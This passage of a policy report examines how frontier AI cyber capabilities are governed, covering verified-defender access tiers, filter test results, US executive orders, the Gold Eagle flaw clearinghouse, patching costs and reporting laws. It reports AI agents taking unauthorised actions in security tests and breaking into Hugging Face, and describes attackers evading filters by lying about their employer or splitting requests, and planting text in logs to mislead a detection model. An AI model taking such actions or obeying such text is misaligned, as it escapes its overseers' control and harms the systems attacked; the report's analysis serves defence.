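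In August, Anthropic tried another approach, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They could not give the model their own instructions, such as a request to write an exploit. This removes much of the risk, but an attacker could still use a list of flaws in code that runs on someone else's computers, so the service's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own.

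### Three tiers of verified users

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered verified customers weaker filters on less capable models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the filters on its public models block most cyber work. Verified customers can now apply for one of three tiers. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and the test results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

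| Access | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Test attacks completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Everyday secure programming, such as reviewing code | – | – | 0 |
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Also writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations | 75 | 34 |
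| Specialized Access | Also testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | 25 | – |

Anthropic ran the test itself, giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attacks. For unverified users, the filters stopped every attempt at the first request. In the defence tier, they interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts. In the red-team tier, they interrupted none, and the model succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives practically the same rate, 67.6 per cent, for the model without safeguards. The red-team tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but the test did not trigger those blocks.

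The red-team tier therefore relies almost entirely on verification to prevent misuse. If the test is a fair guide, a malicious applicant who was wrongly approved would complete about 8 per cent of such attacks in the defence tier and 68 per cent in the red-team tier. The defence figure may be too low for a determined attacker, who could rephrase a blocked request or divide it into harmless-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did.

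The checks for the red-team tier are correspondingly strict. A testing firm must show, for example, an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a numbered flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. GTG-1002's operators only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms, a lie these checks would have exposed. The checks would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence service willing to set up a real company, hire certified testers and wait a year.

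They also exclude some honest people. Independent researchers, who find many flaws, can apply only for the defence tier. Defenders at every level may still run into blocks on permitted work, and most have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. That requirement may deter a ministry from applying if it worries about giving a foreign company a list of its weaknesses.

OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained specifically for security work, at the top. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with OpenAI's plan of trying to make its tools widely available to people who could prove their identity. By October the two companies' approaches had largely converged. Google took part as a Glasswing partner,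 using a competitor's model to search its own software. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, agreed in May to let the US government test its models.

### Testing before release

That agreement was with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, and all five are voluntary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes weakened a model's safeguards before handing it over so that testers could see what it could do without them.

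A test can reveal a dangerous ability in time for the developer to add filters or restrict access. It is less reliable as proof that a model is safe, because the score depends on the software around the model and on how hard the testers try. In Booz Allen's comparison, one cheap piece of software changed the result. Filters are hard to test for the same reason. Anthropic tested Fable 5 before release but missed the weakness that Amazon found.

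Testing is also risky because testers often switch safeguards off. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, months before any planned release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Mythos 5 agents took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents took the other two. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring. Every agency involved in further government testing would need the same precautions.

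### Section 3 of Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) sets up a review for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. Models above the threshold count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

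Under the order, developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they give the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries instead describe this as 30 days before public release. Government testers would see the model first, selected defenders next and the public last. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The section cannot be used as authority to require a licence or permit to develop or release a model.

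An earlier draft of the order had a review period of 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as welcoming the cut to 30 days because developers could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. Sacks also said the review was only for models that bring a "meaningful step-change" in cyber abilities, but the order's text does not say this. If officials follow his reading, a developer could make a large improvement through a series of modest releases, none of which would need a review.

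Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a voluntary review is the most a president can impose without Congress, because no existing law clearly allows the government to demand a model. But the order's bar on licensing applies only to the section that contains it. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export law to require a licence for foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers that saw this have a strong incentive to submit their models for voluntary review.

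### How the review has worked

The agencies finished the framework at about the 60-day deadline, and White House staff went over it with selected companies on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but one person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Developers hand over a nearly finished model, which stays in a high-security environment, reportedly with limits on access even for the company's own staff. Such limits could reduce the danger from models that a company uses internally before release, but they would come late, when the model is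 almost complete. OpenAI's unreleased model was causing trouble in tests by early May, long before it was ready for sale.

The framework appears to cover only models that their developers can still withdraw or filter, which excludes open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. The government could hardly compel Z.ai to submit GLM-5.3, but it could have offered American open-weight developers the same review. Nolan reports that some of these developers fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

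CAISI's results have also become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September, so the pause either had ended by then or did not apply to Chinese models.

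Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, and the tasks may reveal flaws the NSA knows about. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners or to the length of the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

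The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses that would remain even if the benchmark were excellent. A major developer could decline to take part, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem. Government systems would also accumulate model details and cyber-threat data, which would attract intruders.

### The White House Accord and the EU's AI Act

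Order 14409 covers models shortly before release. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, also covers training. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for cyber and other risks and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that these controls work, and both will report to a committee of the company's board.

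The accord's promise to prevent unintended access is more relevant to the Hugging Face incident than anything in the order. OpenAI had warning signs in May and June, and an auditor might have asked why the tests continued. But the accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, although plaintiffs have already sued several AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

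The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. A code of practice, written to help developers comply, lists cyber offence among the risks to assess. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

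These duties would cover much of what is voluntary under the American schemes. They don't require a licence, so a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. They also give European defenders no right to use a model that its developer offers only to selected partners. The number of computing operations used in training is also an imprecise measure of danger, since a smaller model trained specifically in security could be better at attacks than a larger general one.

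### Whether the head start works

The argument for staged access has three premises: defenders who get a model early will find the important flaws, they will repair those flaws before attackers have a similar model, and attackers will not get the model itself in the meantime.

The evidence for the first is good. Glasswing partners had confirmed 129,000 flaws by July, and Anthropic had confirmed another 5,500 by October through its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical.

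The weaker premise is that flaws will be repaired during the head start. If the number of unrepaired flaws halves every *h* days, the share left after *H* days is 2^(−H/h). About 140 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By then, a company that halves its unrepaired flaws every 30 days would have had about 4 per cent left, while one that needs 180 days would have had 58 per cent. Many open-source projects are slower still, judging by the fact that Anthropic knew of patches for only 12 per cent of its reports by November. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

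Attackers can also study the partners' patches to learn about the flaws they fix, so users who install an update late could be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

In June the company predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Less than three months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in some exploit tests, though it comes from only one developer and the newest closed models are still well ahead. Staged access therefore has to start again with each stronger model, and each head start may last only a few months.

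People without permission reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A few curious users would do little to reduce the head start that approved partners get from early access. But an intelligence service needs only one working account, and the chance that someone loses control of an account grows with each partner. If each of 200 partners had an independent 1 per cent chance of this in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 87 per cent.

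The October tiers limit the damage from such a theft. Where the rules allow access keys at all, the keys must expire within seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. That still gives a thief enough time to use a model that writes exploits in hours. Monitoring has to detect the thief within that time, which is easier if the thief behaves differently from the real customer.

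Staged access thus works best for suppliers that can repair their software and deliver the update quickly. Volunteer projects benefit more from help with repairs than from an earlier list of flaws. Anthropic has moved in this direction with a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund pays in credits for using Claude, and many maintainers need time most.

### Who should choose the defenders

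Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data, and that AI companies now help decide who gets it. A developer has some claim to this role because it knows what its model can do, sees how customers use it and can close an account within minutes. But it answers to its owners, and it has more reason to serve a large customer than a rural hospital.

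A government can consider the country's needs as a whole and may know which companies are fronts for foreign spies. The White House was already influencing the choice of partners before the order. In the spring it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. But officials who can block a partner in private could favour their political allies, and a rejected company would have no published rule to invoke.

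The NSA has its own conflict of interest because it also uses secret flaws to spy. A month of exclusive access to a new model could help it find flaws, and keep them secret, before Microsoft or the Linux developers can repair them. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models, but the framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the process can check whether it forbids such searches. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, which would reduce this conflict.

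Allies have even less information. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government can qualify as a trusted partner. Published criteria would help allies as well as American companies. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define partners by their function. Under that definition, a small company that maintains software for a thousand waterworks could qualify ahead of a famous bank.

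### Safety and sales

Critics of restricted access suspect a commercial motive, because a model considered too dangerous to sell attracts attention and scarcity supports a high price. Once Glasswing partners had used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Early partners that build the model into their work may also find it hard to stop using it.

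Simple profiteering doesn't fit the record. Restricting the model to a few dozen partners meant turning away many paying customers, and the price fell as access widened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at prices starting from $8 and $40, about a third of the earlier price. OpenAI, a direct competitor, adopted a similar tiered system. A shortage of computing power may explain part of the early restriction, but that would be a practical limit more than a marketing plan.

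The conflict of interest is clearest where Anthropic competes with its own customers. A security firm that wants to offer its clients a service based on these models needs Anthropic's approval for each product, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients instruct the model directly. Anthropic decides on these applications while selling its own scanner, Claude Security. The rule has a sound safety reason, because the firm's clients have not gone through Anthropic's checks. An outside body that heard appeals could test whether Anthropic applies the rule fairly. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over such work. Six months later it gave the US government a part in reviewing the top tier, but kept the decisions on the other two tiers.

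## Safeguards in software and infrastructure: repair, isolation and reporting

Checks on a model's customers don't stop an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server. Fixing software flaws and keeping intruders away from a utility's pumps work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. But thousands of suppliers, utilities and volunteers have to do that work, and the proposals are usually clearer about what they should do than about who will pay them.

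### Writing software with fewer flaws

Scanning new code with AI before release saves customers from having to install a patch later, but the supplier pays for the model and for the engineers who check its work. In Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, a person has to approve every change. Outsiders can't easily measure the benefit, because a flaw that developers remove before release never gets a CVE number.

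Attackers can search released software for vulnerabilities with newer AI models, which may find flaws that earlier models missed. The supplier therefore has to keep scanning a product for as long as people use it. A company that sells cheap routers has little reason to do this, because it earns nothing from its customers after the sale.

Memory-safe languages prevent one large family of errors. In October 2026 Ars Technica reported a serious flaw in the open-source code that nearly all firmware makers build on. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the 16-year-old code copied incoming error messages into a fixed-size space without properly checking their length, so an overlong message could overwrite the memory next to it. A program written in a memory-safe language such as Rust checks the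 length and stops if the message doesn't fit. The machine may still crash, but the attacker doesn't gain control of it.

The best evidence that safer programming languages reduce memory errors comes from Android. Google reported in 2024 that these errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent. It did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most old code alone, reasoning that flaws become rarer as code ages and people fix them. AI weakens that reasoning, since models keep finding flaws that survived for decades. The case for rewriting old code is now stronger than it seemed in 2024, though rewriting costs money and can introduce new errors.

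Safer languages don't prevent logic errors. In November attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers. On some Linux systems the flaw let outsiders into accounts that should not accept a password, as the November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. The program appears to have checked passwords incorrectly, a mistake that a programmer could also make in a safer language such as Rust.

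In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on handling flaws, proposes that governments consider making commercial suppliers liable for insecure software and require them to spend a share of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. Liability would give the router company a reason to keep scanning. It would also raise prices, and courts would have to decide which flaws a careful supplier should have found, a standard that would change with each new AI model.

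### What section 2 of Order 14409 requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary review of AI models, while section 2 covers the systems those models might attack. Most of section 2's deadlines were 30 days after 2 June 2026. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, to "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The government's personnel office had 60 days to widen its recruitment of security specialists.

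The order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides no money of its own. It tells the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools for detecting flaws. These grants would pay for finding more flaws, although maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with.

CISA's Directive 26-04 has the most force. It gives civilian agencies as little as three days to repair critical flaws, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). CISA set a three-day deadline when it listed the OpenSSH flaw as exploited on 9 November. Agencies still need enough staff to meet these deadlines, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that they were already missing the mandatory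 deadlines in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The directive also doesn't bind private companies or local utilities.

### Gold Eagle, from report to patch

The White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July. A bank's AI scan might find a flaw in an open-source library that many other companies use.

| Step | Who acts | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reports the flaw to Gold Eagle | The bank | Fear of lawsuits or regulators |
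| Software removes duplicates and checks that the flaw is real | CISA and the Treasury | Flaws that only a person can judge |
| A report that qualifies opens a case on a disclosure platform | CISA | Too few analysts |
| The library's maintainers write and test a patch | The maintainers | Lack of time, and nobody can compel them |
| CISA, the maintainers and the bank publish together | All three | A leak, or maintainers who don't respond |
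| Companies install the patch | Each company | Lack of staff, or equipment that can't stop |

ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the handover to VINCE, the disclosure platform CERT/CC has run at Carnegie Mellon University since 2020. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open a successor on 17 September and accept reports only there after 17 November. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency may publish a flaw after 45 days, even without a patch, if the supplier doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable.

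There is little evidence that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse has produced results. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that it was already receiving reports of flaws, but gave no figures for flaws or patches. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found its value still unclear. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record repair rates from the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

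Experts disagreed about which steps need a government. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thinks the worry about validation is probably a little outdated, because organisations that use Mythos have become better at separating real flaws from false ones. Participants can avoid duplicating each other's searches, but researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like. Three industry projects, from the Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat, already do some of the same work.

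Lorenc and others see more value in telling operators about a flaw and how to respond. The government knows which industries hostile states are targeting, and it can suggest other ways to protect a controller that nobody can patch. But Moussouris objects that no single order of repairs set by a central office would suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The advice would therefore help most if it explained how attackers were using a flaw and let each organisation decide what to repair first.

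The Treasury leads Gold Eagle partly because large banks were among the first to use Mythos. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, objects that Congress gave this job to CISA and that the government should restore the staff it cut there. CISA does help run the programme. Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months while other people searching the same code find the flaws.

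The bank also takes a legal risk. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a submission could expose the bank to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, cautions that this protection has conditions, and that sending a report through a university's platform may not count as sharing it with the government.

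### One store of unpatched flaws

A thief who broke into Gold Eagle could collect flaws from many suppliers at once. Similar collections of flaws already exist. In November, Anthropic knew of nearly 4,500 reported but unpatched flaws in 680 open-source projects. A thief who stole its list would get all of them, compared with about seven on average from a single project's list. Gold Eagle would add the flaws of banks and other infrastructure companies.

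The government's security record gives some cause for concern. Luta Security notes that keys to CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that in late 2026 an intruder got into part of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which took some systems offline. Neither incident involved Gold Eagle. Flaws can also leak without being stolen. In October, somebody sent a batch of Linux kernel bugs to a public mailing list instead of the private security list, the same week that the PHP flaws got out early.

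At Gold Eagle's launch, officials said they were building a way to share information about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The simplest precaution is for Gold Eagle to hold less information. It could keep enough to recognise a duplicate, leave the working details with the maintainers, and delete its copy once a patch is out. Analysts would then find it harder to check the reports themselves.

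People who find flaws may also worry that a spy agency will use what they report. CISA exempts reports to its disclosure programme from the review in which agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret, but it wrote that rule before the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Pentagon helps run. A public promise that the exemption applies as soon as a report arrives would require no funding and might persuade more people to report flaws.

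### Who pays for repairs

The largest private contribution described here is Anthropic's $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The grants are meant for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs and making whole classes of attack impossible. The company had earlier given $4 million in cash. If a year of an experienced developer's time costs $200,000, the cash would pay for 20 years of work. Split evenly among the 680 projects with reported flaws, that is about seven working days each, far less than the PHP repair took.

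Credits can still save maintainers time if a model writes a good patch and tests it. They help least where the obstacle is a disagreement over design, as it was with PHP. Some projects are changing how they work at their own expense. OpenSSH's developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because they have seen other researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had identified.

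Greg Brockman's suggestion that governments might repair other people's servers has a partial precedent. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed attackers' backdoors from hundreds of American mail servers before telling the owners. It didn't patch the servers, so they remained open to further attacks.

A law could also allow officials to install patches, but only on servers that attackers have already taken over and whose owners haven't answered a warning. Taxpayers would pay for the work, and the law would have to specify who compensates a hospital if a patch stops its booking system. Governments would also have to tell owners how to recognise an official patch, since criminals would send fake ones.

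### Limiting the damage

Even an owner who installs every patch as soon as it is released is exposed if the exploit came first. In March the security company Mandiant found that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches. In the exposure model, that gap adds seven machine-days per machine. Owners therefore also need defences that work when an attacker is already inside the system.

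Segmentation keeps an intruder in the office network away from the plant, but the owner also has to be confident that it worked. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They didn't reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. A company that has tested its barriers, and can bill its customers without the office network, is less likely to shut down its own service.

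Manual operation worked in Ukraine in December 2015, when attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. A plant can't do this if it has no manual controls or no staff who remember how to use them. Maintaining the ability means paying for drills and extra people on each shift. The owner bears this cost while the whole country benefits, so there is a good case for public money or a legal duty to maintain manual operation.

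A recovery drill tests whether an organisation can rebuild its systems from backups and how long that takes. If one person needs three hours to rebuild each of 40 computers, the office will be without some of them for three working weeks. Backups need to be offline, because an intruder who controls the network can encrypt any copy connected to it.

AI can help staff notice an intruder sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that a network records a million events a day, ten of them caused by an intruder. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises about 1,010 alarms, only about one in a hundred of them real. If an AI model then dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps the real ones, staff have about 20 left to check, half of them real. But the model could also dismiss a real alarm, and an intruder might plant text in the records to make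 it do so, so a detection agent needs the same narrow permissions as any other agent.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for AI in critical infrastructure, which combines limited permissions with isolation, human approval and a way to undo the system's actions. CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and partners in several other countries gave similar advice in December 2025, in joint principles for AI in operational technology. They advise operators to send data out of the plant for an AI system to analyse, without giving that system permanent access to the plant, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and operators who follow it lose some of the speed that made AI attractive.

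### Reporting laws and what is in force

Reporting an attack can help protect other organisations. If three waterworks describe the same unusual login within a day, CISA can warn other waterworks before the attacker reaches them. The agency's new reporting form, introduced on 9 November, uses standard terms for attackers' methods so that staff can connect such cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Most private organisations in the United States are still not required to fill it in.

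| Rule | Whom it covers | Main time limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US information-sharing law of 2015 | Anyone who shares threat information voluntarily | None | In force until 11 December |
| US incident-reporting rule | Larger organisations in 16 critical sectors, and some small ones | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment | Not in force |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report | In force through national laws |
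| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | 24 hours for a first warning about an exploited flaw | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |

Congress ordered the incident-reporting rule in 2022. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Companies have objected to the cost and to reporting the same incident to several agencies, and the rule will include some exceptions for organisations that have already reported to another agency.

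The 2015 law encourages companies to share cyber threat information by protecting them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims and keeping what they share out of public records requests. CNA adds that the law covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

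The current extension came with a temporary funding bill, and both expire on the same day. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported at the end of November that there was no agreement on a replacement for the funding bill, though another temporary bill seemed inevitable. A senior official warned in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Contracts could replace some of the law's protection, but they can't exempt companies from antitrust law or government files from records requests.

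The European laws rely more on duties. NIS2 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. EU countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and several were late. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts the cost of safer products on manufacturers, who from December 2027 must build in security and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. That is short for an industrial controller, which may run for 20 years. The Act exempts volunteers who give their code away.

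The Act's reporting duty creates another valuable store of information, because a manufacturer may have to report an exploited flaw before it has a patch. The EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already using, whereas China requires suppliers to report every flaw. An intelligence service that read the European reports would therefore learn of fewer flaws, but customers would still be exposed to them.

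The United States also lacks a body to investigate major incidents, having dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025. A bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would create one inside CISA for cyber and AI incidents. The new body's findings could not lead to penalties, which might make companies more willing to explain their mistakes. It could not require anyone to adopt its recommendations.

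### The encryption statement of 2 December

On 2 December 2026 the US government urged critical industries to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a sufficiently large quantum computer could. Nobody has publicly shown one that large, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later if one is built.

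Organisations can use a standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca to decide when to start changing their encryption. Let *x* be the number of years an organisation's data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break the encryption it uses now. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable while it must still be secret. A ministry that must keep data secret for 15 years and needs five years to change its encryption is already late if *z* is less than 20.

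The statement gave AI as its reason. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes it as warning of the "inevitable widespread use" of AI by criminals and adversaries, while adding that AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. The article describes no AI attack on encryption. But AI could shorten *z*, by helping engineers build quantum computers or by finding a mathematical shortcut that lets ordinary computers break encryption. It could also shorten *y*, because a model can search old programs for outdated encryption and help replace it.

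AI could also find weaknesses in the new post-quantum encryption methods. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate in the American competition to choose post-quantum standards. Many organisations therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to make the change in federal systems and to help infrastructure owners with theirs. The December statement is only advice for private companies. Eight technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, endorsed it, and their updates will make much of the change for ordinary users. Owners of older equipment may have to replace it.

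Stronger encryption would not have stopped the attacks on PHP, because a server has to decrypt data to use it, and an intruder on the server can then read it. Nor would it protect a controller that obeys any correctly written command. Stronger cryptography matters more for software updates, because computers check a digital signature to confirm that an update comes from its supplier. An attacker who could forge signatures could send malicious software to every customer.

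### A water utility with one IT employee

Suppose the only IT employee at a town water utility serving 8,000 people also looks after the printers and the billing system, and has about ten hours a week for security. Microsoft's November release alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws. Reading about each one for five minutes would take up all of the employee's security time for more than nine weeks.

The employee should begin with equipment that anyone can reach from the internet. The attackers in the August warning about Siemens controllers searched for such equipment, and closing the connection protects it without a patch. The employee will need to ask every contractor how it connects. Some contractors will lose a convenient connection and have to drive to the site or use a connection that requires a second proof of identity.

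Next, the operators spend a day running the pumps and valves by hand and reading the gauges themselves. This takes little of the IT employee's time and protects the town against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The same week, the employee can copy the controllers' programs and the billing records to a disk kept offline, then restore them to a spare machine.

Organising the patches is worthwhile only after these steps. Office computers and browsers can update themselves. A faulty update may stop office work for a day, but that is acceptable because it does not interrupt the water supply. For everything else, the employee can start with CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, as Hackaday suggests. About 95,000 flaws received CVE numbers in the first ten months or so of 2026, but only around 200 were added to the catalogue, or four or five a week, and the utility will own few of the affected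 products. The catalogue lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so the earlier steps have to protect the utility in the meantime.

The utility can't patch its controllers alone, because the supplier has to provide an update and confirm that it won't disrupt the plant. It can't monitor its network at night. It also can't assess a long list of flaws from an AI scan, so the tools promised in section 2 would add to its work unless they came with someone to help. Its encryption will change when its suppliers change theirs. The utility may also have to report attacks, because CISA's 2024 proposal covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people. The same person would then have to write the report while trying to stop the attack.

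Ten such utilities could share a security engineer. If the engineer cost $150,000 a year, each utility would pay $15,000, or a little under $2 per resident. The engineer could check the barriers between office and plant systems, deal with suppliers and run the drills. If one flaw hit all ten utilities on the same day, nine would have to wait for the engineer while their operators turned the valves by hand, as they had practised.
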